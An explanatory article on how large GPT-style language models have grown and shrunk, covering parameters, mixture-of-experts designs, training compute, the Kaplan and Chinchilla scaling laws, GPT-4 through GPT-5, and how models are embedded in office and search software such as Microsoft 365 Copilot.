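# How large GPT-style language models are expected to become, and what changes as they enter office and search software

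## What size means in a language model, and what embedding one in software involves

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The best-known series is GPT ("generative pre-trained transformer"), which the American company OpenAI began in 2018. It reached a mass public through the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are also GPT-style models. For several years OpenAI improved its models largely by making them bigger, and people began using the next model's size as shorthand for how much it would be able to do. Since 2023 Microsoft, Google and other software companies have also built GPT-style models into search engines, word processors and email programs. People use these models as features of products they already use, and many could not name the model.

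Whether language models keep growing depends partly on the cost of running them in search and office software. A bigger model costs more to run on every request, and a search engine or an office suite generates a very large number of requests. The word "size" covers several quantities, which have not moved together since about 2023.

### How a model produces text

A model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "Please find the report", a good model gives "attached" a high probability and "purple" a very low one. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023)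 treats this loop as the main source of a large model's running costs.

The model computes these probabilities through a long chain of multiplications and additions. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in that chain, and training sets their values.

In the first stage, pretraining, the developer starts from random parameters and runs the model over a very large collection of text and computer code. At each position, an algorithm compares the model's prediction with the token that actually follows. The usual measure of error is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right token. If the right token is "attached" and the model gave it a probability of 0.6, the error is 0.51; at 0.9, the error is 0.11. The algorithm then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody enters grammar or facts by hand,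 so the model learns them only as far as they help it predict text.

After pretraining alone, a model continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. Given a question, it may produce five more, as if continuing an exam paper. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on sample requests with good responses, and often on its own attempts, which people or other programs have scored, until it follows instructions and declines some of them. NVIDIA's catalogue page *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512* describes one such "instruct" model, made by the French company Mistral AI. Post-training normally changes the values of the parameters but not their number, so two models of the same size can behave very differently.

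Inference is the use of a trained model. Using the model, for example in a conversation, does not change its parameters, so any information specific to the task has to be in the text the model receives.

### Total and active parameters

In the older "dense" design, a model uses every parameter to process every token. This makes very large models slow, because the chips must fetch each parameter from memory for each token they generate. Patel and Wong calculated that a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips could not run a dense model of a trillion parameters at 33 tokens a second, a rate they considered enough for even very fast readers.

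A mixture-of-experts model uses only part of its network for each token. The developer splits much of the network into parallel sub-networks, called "experts", and adds a small router that scores them for each token. Only the few highest-scoring experts run, and the model combines their outputs. The name is slightly misleading because developers don't assign experts to subjects such as law or chemistry; the division of labour emerges in training. Such a model has two sizes. Its total parameters are all the numbers it contains, and its active parameters are the ones that process any single token.

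Mistral Large 4, which Mistral AI announced in October 2026, has far more total parameters than active ones. Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026) cites company documentation that gives 1.05 trillion total and 49 billion active parameters, so under 5% of the model is used for any one token. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the router picks four of the model's 128 experts, and one further shared expert always runs. That article gives a slightly higher active count, about 52 billion, from the model card (the technical description that accompanies a release). The two active counts may include different components.

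The active parameter count determines how much arithmetic each token requires. The total determines how much memory the model needs, since the next token may use other experts and all of them must be kept in memory. Headlines about a "trillion-parameter model" give only the total. At one byte per parameter, Mistral Large 4 takes up about a terabyte, and every example on its model card runs it on eight graphics processors, as news.at notes. Mistral's previous large model had 675 billion total and 41 billion active parameters, according to NVIDIA's listing, so the total grew by more than half and the active count by about a fifth.

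### Training compute, with GPT-4 as the example

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, meaning a single addition or multiplication. A simple rule estimates it:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six is approximately the number of operations that training takes per active parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the model uses each active parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, or four. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, starts from the same two operations per connection and, for a mixture of experts, counts only the experts that run.

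OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. The figures in circulation go back to Patel and Wong's article, whose details sit behind a paywall and soon spread on social media. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* lists about 1.8 trillion parameters, 16 experts of about 111 billion each, two of them in use at a time, and about 13 trillion training tokens. A copy of one of the posts, LMU Munich's *Leaked Details on GPT-4*, adds 55 billion shared parameters and an active count of about 280 billion. These numbers at least fit one another: two experts plus the shared part make 277 billion, and all sixteen plus the shared part make 1.83 trillion. With the leaked values the rule gives

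6 × (2.8 × 10¹¹) × (1.3 × 10¹³) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

close to the 2.15 × 10²⁵ in the same post. The 13 trillion tokens include repeated passes over the same text, which is correct for this purpose, because the model does the arithmetic anew each time.

The hardware gives a second way to estimate the figure. The post describes 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days. At the A100's rated speed of 312 trillion operations a second, they could deliver about 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the figure implies that they ran at roughly a third of their rated speed. Epoch AI assumes 30% in its worked example of this method, which makes the claim plausible. However, the figure and the hardware details come from the same leak, so this is not an independent check. The post also misstates the computation for each run of the model as 560 trillion operations, where the rule gives 560 billion per token. The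 result is good enough only as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

### Why parameters, compute and capability come apart

The rule multiplies active parameters by training tokens, so a developer can trade one for the other. For example, halving GPT-4's reported active parameters to 140 billion and doubling its training tokens to 26 trillion would leave the training compute unchanged. The compute-optimal split gives the lowest prediction error for a fixed amount of training compute. Developers now often deliberately overtrain, which means training a smaller model on more data than would be optimal. They do this because of what happens after release.

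Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer requests. It takes about two operations per active parameter per token, while training takes about six. Total inference compute therefore overtakes training compute once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. Based on leaked training figures for GPT-4, that point would come at 39 trillion tokens. A hundred million people using 4,000 tokens a day each would reach that total in a little over three months. A smaller model uses less compute for each token. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) cites the surge in demand after ChatGPT and GPT-4 as a main reason developers turned to overtraining. His example is Meta, which kept the parameter count the same from Llama 2 70B to Llama 3 70B but increased the training compute.

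Distillation also weakens the link between size and performance. The developer trains a large model and then trains a small one to reproduce its behaviour, in the simplest version by using the large model to generate the small one's training text. Erdil thinks OpenAI probably made GPT-4o, a cheaper and faster successor to GPT-4, this way, though OpenAI has not confirmed it. When applied to the small model, the 6 × parameters × tokens rule leaves out the compute used to train the large model and generate the text.

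Estimates for GPT-4o and GPT-4 suggest that a model can be much smaller than its predecessor and still take as much compute to train, or more. Erdil estimated that GPT-4o has around 200 billion total parameters, about an eighth as many as GPT-4, and warned that he could be off by a factor of two. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4o's training compute at between 1 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a range that includes the figure for GPT-4.

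Capability, a third property, is what a model can do as measured by tests. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, give the clearest evidence of how capability relates to size because their sizes are public. In December 2024, as Erdil pointed out, Llama 3.3 scored better overall than the original GPT-4 on a combined index of benchmarks. It is a dense model of 70 billion parameters, a quarter of GPT-4's reported active count and about a twenty-fifth of its reported total. Better data, better training methods and more inference compute can all raise a score without adding parameters. A reasoning model is trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. In Erdil's illustration, it may produce ten hidden tokens for each one it shows, and so uses eleven times the computation for an answer of the same length.

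When methods are similar, more compute still generally produces a better model. But tables of compute figures need careful reading. For example, Epoch AI inferred the training compute of Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 Anthropic model, from benchmark scores, and labels the estimate low-precision. A figure inferred from benchmark scores cannot serve as evidence that compute produces high scores.

### From a user's request to an answer inside a product

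Suppose an employee opens Word and asks Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for its office programs, what a client agreed to last month. The model's parameters hold nothing about that client, so the software first retrieves documents or search results and then has the model answer from them, which Microsoft calls grounding. Copilot searches Microsoft Graph, the interface to an organisation's emails, chats and files, and retrieves only what the employee has permission to open. It can also use the web. In the Copilot Chat version, according to Microsoft, the software turns the request into a query of a few words and sends it to the Bing search engine without identifying the user or the organisation. A search engine that writes its own answers works the same way, but uses web pages instead of office files.

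Next, the software assembles the prompt, the full text sent to the model. It combines the employee's request, perhaps fifteen words long, with the retrieved passages and instructions that the employee never sees. If the employee asks for an action, such as reformatting a document, the prompt must also specify what the model may do. Practical 365's *Deep Dive into Copilot for Microsoft 365* explains that Copilot does this by adding a set of permitted commands in a small special-purpose language.

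The model then processes the whole prompt and generates a response token by token. Retrieved text can account for most of the cost. *Mistral Large 4*, from Mistral AI, lists prices of $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens. At those rates, 10,000 tokens of retrieved documents cost 0.7 cents and a 300-token answer costs about 0.06 cents. The cost per question is small, but it adds up in a product that answers hundreds of millions of them, which is why vendors care about active parameters.

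After the model responds, Copilot may retrieve more material. It runs what Microsoft describes as responsible AI checks, along with security, compliance and privacy reviews, and generates any commands for the program to carry out. The employee then sees a draft or a changed document. Grounding makes an answer more specific, but the model is still predicting tokens and can misread a passage or leave out an important clause. Microsoft therefore points users to citations they can check.

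An agent repeats the cycle until the task is done. The model outputs a request for a tool, and the software runs the tool and puts the result into the next prompt. A person may check the work only at the end.

### Who controls which step

This sequence involves four parties: the developer that trained the model, the vendor that sells the software, the customer (usually an employer) that buys it, and the user.

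| Step | Who controls it | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Request | User | The wording, and which files to attach |
| Retrieval | Customer and vendor | The customer sets permissions and any limits on search; the vendor designs the search |
| Composed prompt | Vendor | The hidden instructions, the amount of retrieved text, the permitted commands |
| Model call | Developer and vendor | The developer sets the parameters and trained behaviour; the vendor chooses the model |
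| Answer or action | Vendor, then user | The vendor runs the checks; the user accepts, edits or rejects the result |

Oversight divides along the same lines, and so, roughly, does the law: the EU's AI Act gives separate duties to "providers" and "deployers".

A developer that hosts its own model can change or withdraw it after selling access. Mistral AI's *Changelog* gives an example from its models for reading scanned pages. The name "mistral-ocr-latest" pointed to version 4.0 from 23 June 2026 and to version 4.1 from 16 July, so a vendor whose software called that name got a different model in July without changing its own code. On 29 September Mistral marked version 4.0 for retirement the next day, so a vendor that had specified that version for stability had to move as well. By contrast, anyone who downloads a model with open weights can keep running that exact version. Mistral released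 the weights of Large 4 on 29 October, news.at reports. Its licence requires a separate agreement from anyone who wants to offer the model as a service, but Mistral cannot update or switch off a copy on someone else's servers.

Protecting company data also depends on the customer. According to Microsoft, organisations using Copilot can restrict which document sites it searches and require managed devices or a second proof of identity at sign-in. But the basic safeguard is the file permissions that existed before Copilot arrived. If someone once shared a salary list with the whole company by mistake, every employee has permission to open it, and Copilot may retrieve it for any of them who asks a related question.

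A public search engine has no customer between the vendor and the user. Google, for example, trains the Gemini models and runs the search engine that uses them, so it makes nearly all the decisions in the table. The person searching decides only how to word the query and whether to check the answer.

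## From GPT-1 to GPT-3: parameter growth and the laws that predicted it

Between 2018 and 2020 OpenAI increased the size of its GPT models about 1,500-fold, from 117 million parameters to 175 billion. Since 2022 developers have put much more of their additional compute into training data. But two formulas from the earlier period still shape how developers plan a training run, and the growth led many people to expect a far larger GPT-4 than the leaks describe.

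### From 117 million to 175 billion parameters

*Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues) describes OpenAI's first GPT model, a network of 12 layers that represents each token as 768 numbers. That design works out to about 116 million parameters, close to the usual figure of 117 million. OpenAI pretrained the model on BooksCorpus, a collection of more than 7,000 unpublished books, and then fine-tuned it, which means training it further on labelled examples of each task. It beat the previous best results on 9 of 12 tasks.

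GPT-2 followed in 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters, about 13 times as many as GPT-1. GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020, which made it the largest known dense language model at the time, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). From GPT-2 to GPT-3, the number of parameters increased 117-fold, while the training text increased 14-fold. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) gives 40 gigabytes of text for GPT-2 and 570 for GPT-3.

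GPT-3 attracted attention because it could do many tasks without fine-tuning. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models of between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. They tested the models using only a prompt, which contained an instruction and, in the most generous setting, typically 10 to 100 worked examples. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 86.4% with examples, against a previous best of 68%. Some researchers had argued that scaling was no longer worthwhile on this test, because a recent doubling of model size had raised the score by only 1.5 points. GPT-3 did less well on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, scoring 29.9% against 36.6% for an 11-billion-parameter model that other researchers had fine-tuned for the task.

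### Kaplan's law: put most of the compute into size

OpenAI had a quantitative reason to build GPT-3 so large. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They measured each model's loss, the average of −ln p on text that it had not seen in training. When data and compute were plentiful, the loss fell with the number of parameters N along a simple curve:

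L ∝ 1/N^0.076

Each doubling of N therefore multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. That 5% reduction takes a few thousand extra parameters in a tiny model and a billion in a billion-parameter one. The loss fell in the same way as the amount of data grew, with an exponent of 0.095. Curves like these are called power laws, and they let a developer predict the loss of a large model from a series of small, cheap ones.

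Kaplan and colleagues then worked out how to divide a fixed amount of training compute C between parameters and data. They found that the best model size grows as about C^0.73 and the best amount of data as about C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer should use 5.4 times the parameters and only 1.9 times the tokens.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this advice seems to contradict the exponents, since doubling the data lowers the loss slightly more than doubling the parameters does. The explanation is that larger models learn more from each token, so they need fewer tokens to reach a given loss. Kaplan and colleagues therefore wrote that "big models may be more important than big data" and recommended training very large models and stopping well before they had finished improving.

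Brown and colleagues cite this analysis as their reason for training larger models on fewer tokens than was usual at the time. GPT-3 was trained on only 1.7 tokens per parameter. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Kaplan's formula, with its correction for batch size, gives an optimum of roughly 310 billion parameters for that much compute, so GPT-3 was smaller than the formula's optimum.

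Kaplan and colleagues also calculated where their laws would have to fail. They recommended increasing training data so slowly that the predicted loss eventually falls below what that much data can deliver. They estimated that this would happen at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, and warned that the figures could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. Brown and colleagues found that the trend in loss held for another hundredfold increase in compute, with at most a slight departure at the top of that range.

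### Hoffmann's law: grow parameters and data together

Other developers followed the same approach. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) introduced Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, Google's sister company. Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG reached 530 billion. These models differed greatly in size but were all trained on about 300 billion tokens. Scale improved Gopher most in areas such as reading comprehension and less in logic and mathematics.

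In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, another DeepMind team (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) concluded that such models were far too big for their training budgets. The team trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. In the most direct of their three methods, they fixed a compute budget, trained models of different sizes with it, and plotted the final loss against size. Small models had too little capacity and large ones ran out of compute before they had seen enough text, so the curve had a lowest point in between. They repeated this for nine budgets and extended the line through the lowest points to larger budgets.

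The best model size grows as C^0.49 by this method, and the other two methods gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.46. All three are close to 0.5, so parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. Ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as many of each. The best ratio was roughly 20 tokens per parameter at the scales studied.

The gap between the two laws widens as the compute budget grows. At 10²¹ FLOP, Kaplan's formula gives an optimal size of 4.68 billion parameters, and Hoffmann's first method gives 2.86 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one had the lower final loss. At Gopher's budget, which is more than 500 times larger, Kaplan's formula gives nearly 500 billion parameters, while Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the optimum at between 40 and 70 billion.

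Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the large disagreement between the two studies partly to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually during training. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run, so when they measured a model partway through, its learning rate was still high and its loss was higher than a short run with a schedule matched to its length would have reached. Many of their models were also very small.

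Small models caused a further problem because Kaplan and colleagues left out embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers. According to *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), this omits 93.5% of the parameters in a 5-million-parameter model but only 8.4% in a 900-million-parameter one. The larger model is really 174 times the size of the smaller, but about 2,500 times by Kaplan's count, which makes the best model size appear to rise more steeply with compute than it does. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) also attributes most of the disagreement to this way of counting, combined with the small scale of the experiments.

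### Gopher against Chinchilla

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion by training Chinchilla, a model with a quarter of Gopher's parameters, on more than four times as much data. The rule of six gives training budgets of 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP for Gopher and 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla, but the two budgets were the same by DeepMind's more detailed count.

Their third method fits a formula to the results of all the smaller runs, with N as the number of parameters and D as the number of training tokens:

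L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The 1.69 is the loss from the part of text that no model could predict. The other two terms are the losses due to limited model size and limited data.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Unpredictable part | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
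| Loss from limited data | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Compared with Gopher, Chinchilla's smaller size raises its loss by 0.03, while its additional training text lowers it by 0.09. Limited data adds about five times as much to Gopher's loss as limited size does. On this formula, even an infinitely large model trained on 300 billion tokens would only reach a loss of 1.94, no better than Chinchilla's.

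A difference of 0.06 corresponds to raising the typical probability of the right token from about 13.6% to 14.4%. The difference was much clearer on tests. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla was better in 51 subjects and worse in four, among them college mathematics and formal logic. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a varied collection of tests, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%.

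Besides changing the model's size and the amount of data, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with a newer optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, which improved results somewhat. More training text also makes it more likely that test material was in it, so Hoffmann and colleagues give more weight to MMLU and BIG-bench than to tests of text prediction. They had only two comparable runs at this scale, but they had predicted the direction of the result before training Chinchilla, and its advantage appeared on nearly every test.

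### The 2024 correction

The formula contained an error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, noticed that it implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while DeepMind's other two methods gave about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. They did not have the original data, so they reconstructed it from a published chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. They fitted the same type of formula to 240 of these points.

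Their fit differed from DeepMind's for two reasons. First, DeepMind published the exponent for data as 0.28, rounded from 0.2849. The rounding matters for models trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, and it raises Gopher's data term from 0.22 to 0.25. Second, DeepMind's fitting program stopped before it found the best values, as the original team later confirmed. Stopping early also explained DeepMind's implausibly narrow margins of error, which would have required about 600,000 training runs.

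The corrected formula is

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

and, with unrounded values, it gives about 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla still comes out ahead, but by half as much. An infinitely large model with Gopher's data would now reach 1.95 and beat Chinchilla slightly, so the original formula exaggerated the cost of too little data.

The correction also removes the conflict over the best ratio. At the optimum, 1% more parameters and 1% more tokens must lower the loss by the same amount, or the developer could lower it further by shifting compute from one to the other. Each effect is proportional to the corresponding term in the formula times its exponent. For Chinchilla, the corrected formula gives 0.028 for both, while the original gives 0.028 for parameters and 0.046 for tokens, which suggests an even smaller model with more data.

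Other work supports a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) found it nearly optimal on the Pile, a different collection of text, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the guidance holds under various changes to the original analysis. The ratio is less certain for very large runs. At 10²⁶ FLOP or more, the fit by Besiroglu and colleagues is compatible with anything from 4 to 40. They also cite results from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which found that better data lowers the best ratio. Researchers are still revising the formula. *Skaling* (2026) combines elements of Kaplan's and Hoffmann's versions and, on one set of training runs, predicts the loss of larger models with about a third of the error of Hoffmann's.

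Developers who overtrain their models use well over 20 tokens per parameter. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) cites Llama 3 70B, which has as many parameters as Chinchilla but was trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than 200 per parameter.

### The 100-trillion-parameter GPT-4

After GPT-3, many people expected the growth in parameters to continue. Several participants in the workshop behind *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* thought that much larger models would keep gaining new abilities. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a rumour spread that it would have 100 trillion parameters. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly dismissed it.

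The figure of 100 trillion parameters was implausible even as an extrapolation. It was 570 times the size of GPT-3, a jump about five times as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. It was also a hundred times the size at which Kaplan and colleagues expected their laws to break down. At 20 tokens per parameter, such a model would need 2,000 trillion tokens, while Brown and colleagues described the web collection behind most of GPT-3's training text as nearly a trillion words. Training the model on that many tokens would take 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, over 50,000 times the figure leaked for GPT-4.

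The more reasonable forecasts assumed that loss would keep falling with compute, that lower loss would produce more capable models, and that most of the extra compute would go into parameters. Only the last assumption was wrong. According to a leak, GPT-4 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3. Scaling up GPT-3 by Kaplan's exponent with that much compute would have produced a dense model of nearly 4 trillion parameters. Training on 20 tokens per parameter would have produced one of about 430 billion, much closer to the 280 billion active parameters in the leak. The comparison is loose because GPT-4 reportedly uses a mixture-of-experts design.

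Forecasts of capability, by contrast, were too low. In 2021, a group of 73 competitive forecasters predicted, on average, that the best MMLU score by June 2023 would be 63.4%. Chinchilla passed that in March 2022, with fewer than half of GPT-3's parameters.

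## From GPT-4 to GPT-5: rising capability without steady parameter growth

GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in March 2023, 23 points more than forecasters had expected for that June. OpenAI published the score along with dozens of others but kept the model's size secret. Over the next two and a half years, OpenAI's models kept improving, while their estimated size fell, rose with GPT-4.5, and probably fell again with GPT-5.

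### OpenAI stops publishing sizes

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 as a Transformer, the network design that all GPT models share, trained on public and licensed data. It omits the parameter count, the hardware, the training compute and how OpenAI built the dataset. OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of large models as its reasons. It said it would share more details with outside parties who could advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

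Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, put competition first among the reasons for keeping the design closed, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Stop Questioning OpenAI's Open-Source Policy*. He said of the company's earlier practice of sharing its research, "We were wrong." Patel and Wong rejected the safety reason entirely and argued that OpenAI withheld the design because other companies could copy it.

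OpenAI was more forthcoming about how it had predicted GPT-4's performance. Shortly after the training run began, it fitted a curve to the losses of much smaller models:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is training compute, c is the loss that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are constants from the fit. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from small models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. A similar curve predicted how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems of a given difficulty. It worked for most groups of problems, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest ones. Neither curve includes the number of parameters. OpenAI also set GPT-4's compute to 1 in its charts, which show that the prediction succeeded but not how much compute GPT-4 used.

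Outsiders tried to estimate GPT-4's size from those charts. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) used the published loss and Kaplan's law to estimate about 17 trillion parameters and 28 trillion training tokens. Leaks in July 2023 put the figure at about 1.8 trillion parameters, roughly a tenth as many. The larger estimate depended on the assumption that a model's loss on computer code is comparable to its loss on ordinary language. Code is usually easier to predict, so a much smaller model can reach the same low loss on it.

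OpenAI has not confirmed the 1.8 trillion figure either. The free part of Patel and Wong's article says only that GPT-4 has more than a trillion parameters. Most later comparisons still start from the 1.8 trillion figure, so any error in it carries over to them.

### Why the next models were smaller

Erdil estimated that if models had kept growing as they did after GPT-3, the largest ones at the end of 2024 would have had close to 10 trillion parameters. He thought the leading models had at most about 400 billion. Meta had published the size of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion. From price and speed, Erdil guessed that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had about 400 billion, twice the 200 billion he estimated for GPT-4o. According to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*, Altman had hinted at such a change in April 2023, when he compared the race for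 parameters to the old race for faster processor clock speeds, which had come to a dead end.

Erdil gives several causes, some of which can keep shrinking models for longer than others. The move from Kaplan's scaling law to Hoffmann's could happen only once. It also fits the timing rather badly, because Hoffmann and colleagues published their law a year before GPT-4 came out, and if the leaked figures are right, GPT-4 already had about 46 training tokens per active parameter, more than twice Hoffmann's ratio. The new law therefore helps explain why GPT-4 was not much larger, more than why GPT-4o was smaller.

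Demand for inference is a better explanation, because it made overtraining worthwhile. According to the corrected version of Hoffmann's formula, a model half the size of Chinchilla would reach the same loss with about 2.6 times as many training tokens, which takes 30% more training compute. Each token it then generated would need half as much computation, so the compute saved would equal the extra training compute after roughly 2.5 trillion tokens. A hundred million people using 4,000 tokens a day each would reach that total in less than a week.

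Halving model size a second time is much harder to justify. By the same formula, a model a quarter of Chinchilla's size needs about 21 times as many tokens and more than five times the training compute to match Chinchilla's performance. Below about 11 billion parameters, no amount of text would be enough. Demand for inference therefore keeps developers from returning to the old, larger designs, but it cannot make models smaller indefinitely. Erdil also expected inference spending to grow more slowly than it had just after GPT-4's release, which would weaken the pressure to shrink models.

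Distillation lets a small model perform better than it would if it were trained on ordinary text alone. Developers can repeat it with each generation, but only if someone first trains a bigger or better model for the small one to learn from. Companies can therefore sell smaller models, but they still need large ones in the laboratory.

Reasoning at inference time also pushed developers toward smaller models in 2024, because it made speed more valuable. Developers had aimed for about the speed at which people read, but a reasoning model must also write its hidden steps, and a smaller model does this faster. Erdil expected models to shrink somewhat further for this reason, since not every developer had fully adopted reasoning yet. But he expected a larger model to make better use of a large inference budget than a smaller model given the same budget, because a small model may lose track of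 a long text or miss complicated patterns. Better chips make such budgets cheaper, so over time this effect may favour larger models.

The last cause is synthetic data, which is training text generated by a model. A developer can use compute to produce and select better tokens instead of training a bigger model. Erdil compares this to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which learned from games it played against itself. In late 2024 he thought developers had more to gain from synthetic data as well. The results so far are mixed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that synthetic data has still not replaced real data in pretraining. Careful data selection has done better. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think, an open model with 32 billion parameters that matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with almost 90 times fewer parameters. Stanford HAI credits only data cleaning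 and selection, but OLMo 3.1 Think is also a reasoning model, so some of the gain probably comes from post-training.

Taken together, these causes suggested to Erdil that models would stop shrinking. OpenAI released a much larger one less than three months later.

### GPT-4.5: large, expensive and soon withdrawn

On 27 February 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* described the new model as the company's largest yet for chat. OpenAI had scaled up pretraining, and GPT-4.5 did not write out any reasoning before it answered. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said in a discussion quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* that the company had to spread training across several clusters of computers because the run was too big for one.

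OpenAI compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a cheaper model that it had trained to reason. The scores are percentages:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high setting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38.2 | 62.5 | 15.0 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| Exam questions in several languages (MMMLU) | 81.5 | 85.1 | 81.1 |
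| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.7 | 38.0 | 61.0 |
| Paid freelance programming tasks (SWE-Lancer Diamond) | 23.3 | 32.6 | 10.8 |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on all of these tests. Human testers also preferred its answers, though only in about 57% to 63% of cases, depending on the type of request. However, o3-mini scored far higher in mathematics and on one of the two programming tests.

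The price made the comparison worse. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)* lists GPT-4.5 at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. On launch day, Willison (2025), in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, listed GPT-4o at $2.50 and $10, which made GPT-4.5 30 times as expensive for input and 15 times for output. Few companies would build a model that expensive into a word processor, since an office question with 10,000 tokens of retrieved documents and a 300-token answer would have cost about 80 cents with GPT-4.5 and less than 3 cents with GPT-4o.

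In the launch announcement, OpenAI called GPT-4.5 "very large and compute-intensive" and wrote that it was still deciding whether to keep the model in the API, the service through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their software. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company told developers on 14 April 2025 that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 and did so on 14 July, recommending GPT-4.1 as the replacement. GPT-4.5 had been in the API for less than five months and had never left the preview stage. OpenAI set a later shutdown date, 23 October 2026, for the last version of the much older GPT-4.

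In its notice to developers, which a user reposted in the forum thread *GPT-4.5-preview model will be removed from the API on 2025-07-14*, OpenAI said it was balancing support for current models with development of the next ones. The notice did not mention cost directly. An OpenAI spokesperson told VentureBeat that individual users could still choose GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT at that point (*OpenAI moves forward with GPT-4.5 deprecation in API*).

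### How GPT-5 did better with less training compute

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 was probably the first GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor. This is an inference, because OpenAI has not published compute figures for GPT-5 or GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI considers it very likely.

Reinforcement learning explains how capability rose without steady parameter growth. The developer gives the model problems whose answers a program can check, such as a mathematics question with a known result or code that must pass tests. The model attempts each problem many times, writing out the intermediate steps. The program scores the attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the steps in successful attempts more probable. Over many rounds, the model learns to write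 longer chains of steps, check its results and start again when an approach fails. This adds no parameters, but each answer takes more inference compute.

Earlier post-training affected test scores much less. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer. GPT-4 did about equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after this step, so OpenAI attributed its exam results mainly to pretraining.

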